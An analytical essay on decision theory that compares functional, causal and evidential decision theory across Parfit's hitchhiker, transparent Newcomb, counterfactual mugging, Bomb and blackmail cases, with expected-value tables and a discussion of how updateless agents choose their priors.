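Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. The ex ante values rise by that amount, from −$10,990 to $990,010 and from −$990,000 to $11,000, and the break-even accuracy remains about 50.03%. An agent who finds B empty still has a choice, whereas the hitchhiker has none if the driver leaves her behind. But the predictor ignores that choice, and an agent who wants money takes the $1,000.

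The match is less exact in how the driver predicts. She detects lies, and a lie is something the speaker doesn't believe, so a CDT agent who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay could pass the test, ride to the city and keep her money. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by assuming that their agents know what they would do on arrival, and when they argue for the equivalence they describe the driver as predicting payment. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene had already argued that what matters in such cases generally is whether others can reliably predict the agent. He rejected earlier accounts on which her beliefs, dispositions or intentions are "transparent" to others. With the case amended in this way, he calls the hitchhiker an "open Newcomb problem", identical to Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box already opened.

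The two cases also differ in timing. The hitchhiker was in the desert before the driver judged her, so she once held the probabilities that an ex ante evaluation uses, and she had good reason then to want to be someone who pays. An agent at the boxes may never have heard of the predictor until the boxes were already full, in which case nobody ever held those probabilities. This difference doesn't matter to an FDT agent, but it might matter to a causal decision theorist who cares about carrying out her earlier plans, because she could have formed a plan in the desert while it could still affect the driver. Once she is in the city, however, paying can't affect the driver's decision, just as leaving box A behind can't affect the predictor's.

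### Why people pay the driver and take both boxes

Many people would pay the driver and yet take both boxes, which is odd if the problems are equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing explains this. The money in the boxes is vivid in transparent Newcomb, while death in the desert is vivid in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker who doesn't pay also betrays someone who saved her life.

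The vividness of the money probably does little to explain why taking both boxes looks sensible. In James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist deposits $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account on Friday if he predicts that she will refuse the thousand-dollar bill he offers her on Monday. Greene extends the story to the transparent problem by having the psychologist tell her whether he made the deposit. The million is then only a bank entry, but taking the bill looks as sensible as taking both boxes did. Greene thinks Joyce's version makes it especially clear that refusing the bill achieves nothing.

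The moral explanation is more plausible. Suppose the agent would mind betraying her rescuer as much as losing $5,000. Then paying is better ex post as well, since she would rather lose $1,000 than betray the driver. A CDT agent with these values pays, and since the driver can see that she will, she usually gets the ride. Schwarz also recommends building a CDT agent who cares about the right things as the remedy for blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma. On this account, people who say that the hitchhiker should pay may be thinking of gratitude and promises, so we can agree with them without taking a view on whether to evaluate acts ex ante or ex post.

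We can remove the moral element by replacing the driver with an ownerless vehicle that scans people in the desert and carries only those who would burn $1,000 on arrival. Ex ante, burning the money is just as good a policy as paying the driver. Yet someone who has reached the city and is about to burn $1,000 looks about as strange as someone who leaves box A behind. If that reaction is common, the intuition in favour of paying depended mostly on the driver.

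Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it weakens the intuition for paying the driver as much as the intuition for taking both boxes, so they cannot use the hitchhiker to make one-boxing look sensible. Their positive case has to rest on other arguments, the most important being that FDT agents get more utility.

### Taking both boxes on sight

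Schwarz argues that the agent should take both boxes because she can see the money and is guaranteed $1,000 more than if she takes one. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. He regards this as one of several situations in which irrationality is rewarded.

Schwarz also denies that FDT agents do better in every sense. He says that an agent who sees a million in box B does better if she follows CDT, and that the same is true if she sees an empty box. With Drescher's predictor, he is wrong about the empty box, because an FDT agent who sees it also takes both boxes. He is right about the full box, as the 100 lucky two-boxers show. A commenter objected that if the predictor never errs, a CDT agent cannot see a full box, so the case in which she does better is impossible. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors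 who are extremely reliable but can be wrong.

In the same January 2019 reply, he proposed that instead of averaging over a population, one should ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He thought selfish CDT agents would generally win on this test, though he admitted he could not prove it was better than the average.

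The test is harder to carry out than it sounds. Suppose an experimenter puts 10,000 agents of each kind in front of two full boxes, whatever their dispositions. If she tells them that she did this, the FDT agents also take both boxes, since the contents no longer depend on their policy, and both groups get the same amount. If she lets them believe that a predictor filled the boxes, each FDT agent loses $1,000 because of a false belief, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents only when their beliefs about the situation are accurate. To get the result Schwarz wants, one has to keep the predictor and compare the 9,900 one-boxers with the 100 two-boxers who saw a full box, ignoring why there are so few two-boxers.

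He doesn't ask because he thinks that how an agent came to be in a situation generally doesn't matter to what she should choose there, as he wrote in a comment of May 2020. Two-boxing follows from that premise. The 9,900 empty boxes may explain why most two-boxers are poor, but on this view they have no bearing on what an agent should do when she can see $1,001,000. Without the premise, the extra $1,000 shows only that two-boxing is better in one of the situations that her policy affects.

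Yudkowsky and Soares need the opposite premise, that what an agent would have received in situations she now knows she is not in can make her present choice right or wrong. They do not state it in those terms, but write that FDT agents get more utility "in expectation", and that an agent inclined to take both boxes will find box B empty 99 times out of 100. Both statements are true under the prior, and Schwarz accepts the figures behind them. He also accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should take into account which problems it would then face. But an agent in front of a full box is not choosing what kind of agent to build, so Schwarz needs a further reason to judge her act by the engineer's calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to precommit to an act, then it is rational to behave as though one had. But they also say that this argument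 gets its force from FDT agents achieving more utility, which is true only when utility is evaluated ex ante.

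## Counterfactual mugging and the choice of prior

An agent who leaves box A behind can already see the million dollars that her disposition earned her, and a hitchhiker who pays the driver has already been rescued. In Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent who pays has received nothing and never will. Nesov posted the problem on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early work on updateless theories appeared.

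Omega is a predictor whom the agent knows to be accurate and completely honest. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

Ex ante, the two policies are worth

Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

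Refuse: $0

Ex post, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Nesov rules out several reasons for paying. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so she could not have signed a contract penalising her for refusing. She will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she can't justify paying on the grounds that a copy of her in another branch is collecting the money. He asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is "an example of winning".

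Paying can have the higher ex ante expected value even if Omega sometimes errs. Let r be the chance that Omega correctly predicts that a payer would pay, and s the chance that it mistakes a refuser for a payer. Payers average $5,000r − $50 and refusers average $5,000s, so payers do better whenever r exceeds s by more than one percentage point. If Omega is right 99% of the time about both groups, payers average $4,900 and refusers $50.

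### Why it is harder than transparent Newcomb

Suppose that 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers each meet a perfect Omega once, and that the coin divides each group evenly.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 5,000 get $10,000 | 5,000 lose $100 | $4,950 |
| Refusers | 5,000 get nothing | 5,000 lose nothing | $0 |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, nearly all the one-boxers got the million, and they got it on the same occasion that they left box A behind. In counterfactual mugging, half of the agents disposed to pay lose money, and the other half collect $10,000 without ever paying.

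A one-boxer could also explain away the two-boxers who saw a full box and did better than she did, since there were so few of them. A payer can't do this, because her policy has no effect on which side of the coin she sees. Of the payers, 5,000 see heads and 5,000 see tails, and the same is true of the refusers. Among those who see tails, each refuser ends up $100 better off than each payer. The payer's policy helps her only by changing what she would have received if the coin had landed heads.

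Once the agent has ruled out heads, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, whether she links her options to the rest of the world evidentially, causally or functionally. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, though a CDT agent would seemingly pay if the game were repeated, to improve her chance of getting the $10,000 next time. An FDT agent pays even in the one-off game, because her formula still includes heads with a probability of one half.

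### Dai's updateless reasoning

Dai's first worked example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is counterfactual mugging. He represents the world as a computer program that takes the coin toss as input and starts the agent with $100. If Omega asks for money, the program runs the agent's decision algorithm and subtracts $100 if the output is "give $100". If the coin lands the other way, the program runs Omega's prediction of the same algorithm and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "give $100".

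The agent wants the highest average balance over the two runs. If her algorithm outputs "give $100" when asked, she ends up with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it outputs anything else, she has $100 in both. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues that her decision affects both branches and the branches have equal weight, so she wins more overall by agreeing to pay.

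An agent who reasons like this still takes account of evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Her best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. An agent who updated would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent choose differently in the mugging because what an agent would do after tails affects what she gets after heads.

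### The case against paying

The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so one reader of Nesov's post objected that heads and tails are no longer equally probable, and that paying $100 now cannot increase the agent's chance of getting $10,000 later. Another reader had argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment. Both persuade only someone who already evaluates ex ante.

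Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that some situations reward irrationality. Someone who agrees can accept every figure in the table above. She will say that Omega rewards people on heads for being disposed to do something foolish on tails, and that the $4,950 doesn't make paying any less foolish.

Refusers also face a charge of inconsistency, since an agent who had known of the game before the toss would have wanted to commit to paying. A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) pointed out that sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical theory of choices made in sequence, avoids this charge. A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and plans around them. If she knew of the game in advance, she would expect to refuse on tails, so she would never make a plan to pay and then abandon it. Dai replied that such a chooser would still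 turn herself into a payer before the toss if she could. Soto calls a theory dynamically stable if its followers never need such commitments. The reader thought that this sounded a bit question-begging. That seems right, because a theory meets Soto's standard only if its followers act after the observation as they would have committed to act before it, which already favours the ex ante verdict.

An agent might also care somewhat about what would have happened on heads, counting money in the branch that didn't occur at a fraction w of its value. Paying is then worth $10,000w − $100 to her, so she pays if w is more than 0.01. If the prize were $101 instead of $10,000, she would pay only if w were above 0.99, whereas a fully updateless agent would still pay, for an average gain of 50 cents. Someone who feels that she ought to pay at Nesov's stakes may therefore be far from updateless. The smaller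 prize would be a better test, and the intuition in favour of paying is probably much weaker there.

In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 richer for certain, and one who never pays gets nothing. This does not support the ex ante standpoint, though it looks like a strong argument for paying Omega in general. An EDT agent who has seen tails can reason that, if she pays now, she would very probably have paid on heads too, and so will get the $10,000. She updates and still pays because the money is in her own branch, whereas an agent who pays in Nesov's version gets nothing in the branch where she pays.

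### The comparison with a lost bet

Defenders of paying sometimes compare it to honouring a lost bet. Suppose a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. Either side can refuse to pay after losing, and the predictor will pay only if it predicted that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who honours her bets gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, and one who doesn't gains nothing. Once she has lost, though, paying leaves her $1 worse off than walking away. Most people think she should pay the lost bet, which has the same structure as the mugging.

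A reader of Nesov's post offered a more lifelike case. A lottery has 100 tickets at $100 each and one prize of $10,000. The first 98 tickets have lost, and you are out when the sellers call at your house with the last two. Your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you repay his $100, given that the ticket's expected value was $5,000 when he bought it? Some readers agreed that you owe him the money, but others thought the case differed from Nesov's. Bob is a friend, and repaying him encourages him to do you similar favours. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the prize if you were someone who wouldn't repay him.

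These differences weaken the comparison considerably. Someone who pays a lost bet keeps her word and protects her reputation, and if she values both at more than a dollar, paying is better ex post as well. These motives disappear if the bet is secret, the other party is a machine and the loser has no scruples about breaking her word. The case is then the mugging at lower stakes, and it is much less obvious that she should pay.

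The gambler also accepted her bet from the ex ante standpoint, before the toss, when heads and tails were equally probable for her. Nesov's agent accepted nothing, because she first heard of the game after the coin had landed. The comparison shows that it is not bizarre to hand over money because a coin fell the wrong way, and it explains how people who can be trusted to do so get access to good bets. That supports honouring agreements one has made, but to pay Omega, the agent has to honour an agreement that she only would have made.

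### Where the one-half comes from

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), written for people who would pay, raises the question of where the two 0.5s in Nesov's sum come from. The coin was fair, so they are the probabilities of someone who knows all about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she didn't know of the game before the toss, and by the time she knew of it, she also knew the result.

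Her actual beliefs before Omega appeared may give a different answer. Another reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who is as honest and perceptive as Omega but gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent has a magic box from which No-mega will emerge with probability p, and Omega, with his coin and his offer, with probability 1 − p. Before she opens it, her two policies are worth

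Pay Omega if he asks: $4,950 × (1 − p)

Refuse: $10,000 × p

Paying is the better policy if p is below about 0.331. If p is 0.3, paying is worth $3,465 and refusing is worth $3,000. If p is 0.4, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000.

Now suppose that she opens the box, Omega steps out, and the coin lands tails. If she still counts the heads branch after seeing tails, she needs a reason to stop counting No-mega after seeing Omega. No-mega's absence isn't enough, because the heads branch is absent too. Nesov's figure of $4,950 comes from updating on Omega's arrival but not on the coin.

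A defender of paying can reasonably reply that No-mega is far-fetched. If Omega is a familiar part of the agent's world and nobody has ever heard of No-mega, then p is tiny and she should pay. The defender can add that for every No-mega one could imagine an opposite being who pays people for being willing to pay Omega, and the two might cancel out. But both replies are claims about her prior, and someone with a different prior could reject them. Demski requires each decision problem to come with a construction, a specified way of putting agents into it. This settles the matter for problems on paper, because whoever states the problem chooses the prior, but the problems people face outside thought experiments don't come with a construction.

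### When the coin is a digit of pi

The trouble is worse if the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose that Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. Omega chose which digit to use without knowing its value. (If he had deliberately chosen an odd one, the offer would have been worthless from the start.) He then calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and asks for the money.

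An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so for her the paying policy is worth $4,950, as before. An ideal reasoner knows every mathematical truth, so her prior gives "even" a probability of zero. By that prior, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. Ex ante and ex post evaluation therefore agree for the ideal reasoner but disagree for the ordinary one, though both face the same offer.

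If the ordinary agent should use her own ignorance as the prior, then what she ought to do can depend on when she learned a fact, which is hard to believe. The tenth decimal digit of pi is 5, and it would be absurd for someone who learned this at school to pay Omega on the ground that the digit might have been even. A child who hasn't learned it would assign that a probability of one half. If she then looks the digit up, and Omega asks her for $100 the next day, an updateless agent in her place pays, but her classmate who has always known the digit doesn't.

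Nesov's coin was already deterministic, so someone who knew enough physics could have predicted how it would land, much as a mathematician can calculate the digit. But the digit can be found by thought alone, and it could not consistently have been even. To include the even branch in her sum, the agent must put a value on what Omega would do in an impossible situation. Functional decision theory has no settled account of such situations, which is also why its proponents have no settled way to draw their graphs.

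Dai left this part of his design open. His algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, and he calls his use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. In McAllister's formal version, the algorithm scores its policies only once, so any mathematical mistake the subroutine makes at that point affects everything the agent does. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) objects that, under updateless theories that extend to mathematical beliefs, an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about maths.

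A reader of Soto's post proposed a compromise, in which the agent updates on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would pay Omega if the mugging used a coin toss, but refuse if it used a digit of pi and she had worked out the digit. The compromise is attractive because it never gives her a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The reader admitted that she would lose out if muggings with mathematical coins were common, but didn't expect them to be. Soto objected that philosophers, notably Quine, have doubted whether there is a sharp line between what we learn by calculation and what we learn by observation. That objection seems weak in practice, since it is usually clear whether someone calculated something or observed it. But the compromise needs its own justification. If the agent is right to disregard the news that the coin landed tails because she would once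 have wanted to, it is odd that she would be wrong to disregard the news about the digit for the same reason.

### What a poor prior does

With a coin, the prior seems harmless, because everybody agrees that the probability of heads was one half. A prior that was simply mistaken has the same authority in the calculation. Suppose that an agent grew up giving a probability of 10% to the existence of a spirit who pays $10,000 to people of the right character. The right people are those who would burn $100 on seeing conclusive proof that there is no such spirit. She is now an adult and has seen the proof. By her childhood prior, the two policies are worth

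Burn the money: 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × (−$100) = $910

Keep it: $0

This case has the same structure as the mugging, with "the spirit exists" in place of heads. If she evaluates policies by this prior, she burns $100 because of a being she knows doesn't exist. Seeing the proof doesn't change her choice, since her policy already specifies what to do when she sees it. She burns the money for any prior probability above about 1% that the spirit exists.

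An agent who updates can also start with a bad prior, but its influence usually fades as evidence comes in. An updateless agent's prior keeps its full influence wherever her response to the evidence affects what she would have received had the evidence been different. Her mistakes about the contents of Dai's urn would still gradually stop mattering as she drew more balls, but mistakes about Omega, No-mega or the spirit would keep affecting her choices.

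Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's post, denied that updateless agents have any reason to fear information. He held that learning means reacting to news as your past self would have wanted you to. Soto accepted that such agents learn, but objected that the prior fixes in advance how their actions will depend on what they learn, and that any rule for deciding this well depends on one's beliefs. The spirit example illustrates Soto's point. The girl would have wanted the woman to burn the money, so by Yudkowsky's standard the woman has reacted to the proof correctly.

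Soto worries particularly about several updateless agents with different priors. Suppose two of them are in a standoff. Each gets 10 if she stands firm and the other yields, 0 if she yields, and −50 if both stand firm. If each starts out 90% confident that the other will yield, standing firm has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Both therefore commit to standing firm whatever they learn, and both lose 50. An agent who still responded to what she saw would have yielded to a plainly committed opponent and got 0. But anyone who commits first can exploit such an agent, and the updateless agents were trying to deny each other that advantage.

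### How far back the prior lies

If a girl's prior is a poor guide, the agent might use her prior from a different moment. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, which draws on a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists, reports that they don't agree on which moment to choose. Three answers have some support.

The first is the moment just before the relevant event, such as the toss. This gives the familiar verdict on the mugging and keeps nearly everything the agent has learned, including the proof about the spirit. But she needs a way to decide which event is relevant. If her rule is to forget whatever would make her refuse and remember the rest, she has assumed the answer. With the spirit, "just before she saw the proof" is as natural a moment as "just before the toss", and the probabilities she held then imply that she should burn the money.

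The prior could also be fixed at the agent's creation. One rule, suggested in a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, is that an artificial agent should do what its creator would have wanted, as if the creator had drawn up an enormous table with the best output for every input. An agent that follows this rule pays in the mugging, because paying had the higher expected value when the programmer wrote the code. The rule suits machines, whose designers have beliefs and purposes at a definite time. People have no such designer, and a newborn child has hardly any beliefs by which to evaluate policies. We could instead use the beliefs of a well-informed adult who is ignorant only of certain facts, but then someone has to choose the facts.

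The most radical answer is to use a prior from before the agent existed. The reason is similar to the reason for paying Omega. Someone may have examined the agent's code, or formed an opinion of what she would be like, before deciding whether to create her. If her policy affects whether she comes into existence, a prior that takes her existence for granted leaves out a relevant effect. But if she goes back that far, she can't use anything she has learned about the world. She can use only what she could know by pure reason, and perhaps not even all of that if the digit of pi is to count as uncertain. It is hard to see what would make one such prior better than another. Yet the choice determines what she should do about Omega, No-mega and the spirit, because almost any act can be the best policy under some prior that includes a suitable predictor.

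The argument for evaluating the choice from just before the toss also has no obvious stopping point. If the agent should disregard how the coin landed because she would have committed herself before the toss, she should apparently also disregard what she knew just before the toss if she would have committed herself differently a year earlier. A defender of ex ante evaluation can stop at some point, but has to explain why commitments the agent would have made earlier still don't bind her.

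*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests two ways out. One is a carefully built prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent has become knowledgeable, though nobody has yet produced one. The other is for the agent to ignore what she would have committed to in the past, use everything she now knows to choose policies for the future, and then stick to them. She would pay Omega if, before learning how the coin landed, she had adopted a policy of paying. Nesov's agent had no such policy, so she refuses. An agent who adopts her policies after seeing the proof also gives the spirit nothing. The remaining danger is that a new agent free to rewrite itself could fix its commitments in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing.

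## Bomb, blackmail and the principle of guaranteed payoffs

An agent who pays Omega loses only $100. MacAskill's first objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case in which an FDT agent burns to death trying to save $100. He finds FDT's verdict here much harder to believe than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT.

### Two open boxes

In MacAskill's case Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. These predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor also left a note explaining that the simulation took Right, so the bomb is in Left.

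The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever forecast her choices again, so a reputation for taking Left would be useless to her.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. She reasons that if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, so there would be no bomb and she would keep her $100.

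MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, because an agent who knows all the payoffs does not need to calculate expected utilities.

### Before and after she sees the bomb

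Assume for now that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Ex ante, the two policies are worth

Take Left: −D × 10⁻²⁴

Take Right: almost exactly −$100

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶, which is roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years. Ex post, taking Left is worth −D and taking Right is worth −$100.

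MacAskill overstates the case when he writes that FDT does very poorly in such a case by the standard of utility achieved, however that standard is made precise. Judged by the prior probabilities, Left is better for anyone who would cross a road to collect $100, since crossing a road is far more dangerous than being someone who takes Left. Demski therefore points out that an FDT agent could accuse CDT and EDT agents of failing in Bomb.

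One commenter thought that the case exploits a common bias about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, since most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, 10,000 agents of each kind would fare as follows:

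| | Find the fine in Left | Each loses | Find Left empty | Each loses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-takers | 100 | $1,000 | 9,900 | $0 | $10 |
| Right-takers | 9,900 | $100 | 100 | $0 | $99 |

The disagreement remains when a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb. Left-takers do better on average, but 100 of them knowingly choose the fine over a $100 fee. MacAskill's objection applies to that choice too, although it is less shocking than choosing the bomb.

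### Demski's construction

Demski replies that MacAskill describes the problem from the standpoint of an agent who has already updated. MacAskill mentions the predictor's failure rate, which implies that Left is empty in other cases, and Demski thinks we may insist on counting those cases. He mainly uses his rule that a problem must come with a construction to make this point. If MacAskill had said only that taking Left means certain death and taking Right certainly costs $100, an FDT agent would take Right. CDT and EDT agents would regard that as the same problem as Bomb.

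The demand is reasonable, because the ex ante calculation depends on how often Left-takers find a bomb, and we can't work that out from the overall failure rate MacAskill gives. If only one agent in a trillion trillion were a Left-taker, a predictor who always forecast Right would have exactly that failure rate, and every Left-taker would burn.

The agent's confidence in the story matters too. Another commenter remarked that someone who sees the bomb has more probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose D is $10 million and she initially gives probability h to the story's being false, in which case a stranger tossed a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb. Her initial expected loss from taking Left is then about $5,000,000 × h, which exceeds the $100 cost of taking Right if h is above 1 in 50,000. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts about strange stories would therefore take Right.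 MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts, but few real people could be so sure.

Demski compares MacAskill to someone who criticises a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) similarly emphasises that Left-takers almost never see a bomb, and cites a comment by Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Vaniver likens MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

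The comparison fails because passengers on a falling plane can do nothing about it, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. A closer analogy is an airline that sells cheap tickets only to passengers who, it predicts, would leave the parachutes alone in an emergency. It may well be sensible to become such a passenger, but it doesn't follow that a passenger should leave the parachute alone once the engines have failed, which is the kind of choice MacAskill asked about.

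Demski's reply uses only the odds, so it doesn't require an infallible predictor. It establishes a clear sense in which taking Left is best. But an agent who has seen the bomb still needs a reason to act on odds that no longer reflect what she knows.

### What the simulation saw

One commenter on MacAskill's post asked whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left. If she doesn't, she takes Left, whatever she would do if she saw one. The real agent then finds a bomb only when the predictor errs, and her response to it doesn't affect the prediction. Taking Right is then better both ex ante and ex post, and FDT and updateless agents take it.

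If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter imagined a purely selfish agent in this position. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right. An updateless agent can't reason like this, because she assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is her. The commenter thought this was a real problem for applying updateless theories to humans, who plausibly have selfish values of this sort, but perhaps not for applying them to artificial agents, whose designers need not give them such values.

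Now suppose instead that the agent wants the real person to do well, whether she is that person or the simulation. Left-takers face a simulated bomb every time and a real one only once in a trillion trillion times. A Left-taker who weighs the two possibilities by how often each occurs is almost certain that she is the simulation and that taking Left saves the real person $100. She does better to take Left if D is below about $10²⁶, the same figure as before. A Right-taker faces simulated and real bombs about equally often, so she has an even chance of being real and does better to take Right. Each kind of agent therefore finds her own habit reasonable.

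This argument works only if the agent might be the person simulated to make the prediction. MacAskill could avoid it by having the predictor use another method, such as studying her past choices. One commenter anticipated this and suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious, but that is a strong claim for a decision theory to depend on.

A different ambiguity remains if the predictor forecasts which box the agent will actually take. Consider someone who takes Right if there is a bomb in Left and Left if there isn't. If the forecast is Right, the predictor plants the bomb and she takes Right. If the forecast is Left, she finds no bomb and takes Left. Both forecasts would be correct, so even perfect accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor will make. If it always forecasts Left, she nearly always pays nothing and never burns, so she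 does better than the Left-taker even ex ante. The ex ante case for taking Left therefore depends on the earlier assumption that the forecast is about what she would do on seeing a bomb.

### Making the bad situation impossible

Soares has a more ambitious idea, which is also the title of his exchange with an anonymous correspondent, MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). A comment on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes Soares as claiming that all decision-making power comes from "the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, the point of an algorithm that picks the best act is that it would be a contradiction for it to pick a worse one.

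In Bomb, the idea works if the predictor never errs. Suppose the agent's decision function returns "Left" when she sees a bomb. The predictor would then have forecast Left and planted no bomb, so she could not be seeing one. An agent who would take Right can see a bomb without contradiction. Being disposed to take Left therefore makes it impossible to face the bomb, so no Left-taker burns.

The correspondent in MIRI's exchange suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent and so can't arise, which would make CDT's prescriptions in them irrelevant. A defender of FDT can argue similarly here that a case no FDT agent could face is poor evidence against FDT. Demski goes further and says it can be good if a construction breaks when we try to put a certain kind of agent into it, because this means the agent's decision theory rules out the situation.

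MacAskill's predictor does err, however, and one Left-taker in a trillion trillion sees a real bomb. Her situation involves no contradiction, and if she takes Left, she dies. Another commenter generalised Soares's idea to say that decisions are for making bad outcomes unlikely. This version still applies when the predictor is fallible, but it only restates the ex ante calculation, and the Left-taker who sees the bomb already knows that she is in the unlikely case.

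### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares present a blackmail case as a success for FDT, though it has the same structure as Bomb. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it, and once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts, and the agent has received that letter.

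Ex post, paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents pay. This makes them attractive targets, and they would commit to refusing beforehand if they could. An FDT agent would refuse, so she never gets a letter if the blackmailer's predictions are always right.

Now let e be the chance that the blackmailer mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a payer always gets the letter. Ex ante, the policies are worth

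Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × e

Refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.1%. In their example e is 0.0009 (0.09%), so refusing costs $900 on average and the FDT agent refuses, even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They then write that she would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%". She would still refuse at that rate, because refusing would cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

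With 10,000 agents of each kind and e = 0.0009, nine refusers get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, a total of $9 million. The 10,000 payers lose $1,000 each, a total of $10 million. Refusing is therefore better by $100 per agent on average, but each of the nine refusers who get letters loses $999,000 more than she would have by paying.

Many people admire refusing a blackmailer, but far fewer admire taking the box with the bomb. This is probably partly because real blackmailers come back for more and tell others who pays, so refusing them is often better ex post as well. Yudkowsky and Soares's case excludes those reasons only if the agent will never meet another blackmailer.

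### A demand for one dollar

Schwarz's version is designed to remove them. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting your reaction but not infallible, so you might get the demand even if you follow FDT. You are also rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers.

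A commenter named James objected in October 2022 that FDT agents do pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. He was right about the arithmetic. If giving way costs d and holding out costs D, then holding out is the better policy only when the chance of error is below d/D. The smaller the demand, the better the predictor has to be:

| Case | Giving way costs | Holding out costs | Hold out if the error rate is below |
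|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Schwarz's blackmail, if ruin is worth −$100,000 | $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% |
| Bomb, if death is worth −$10 million | $100 | $10,000,000 | 0.001% |

Schwarz accepted that an FDT agent may pay, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that some blackmailers are reliable enough for her to refuse and still fallible enough to send her the demand. He is right, because an error rate can be below 0.001% without being zero. In one respect, his case is harder for FDT than mechanical blackmail. A policy of refusing can never save an agent more on average than the payment it avoids. In Schwarz's case the average saving is at most $1, yet an agent who receives the demand and refuses is ruined.

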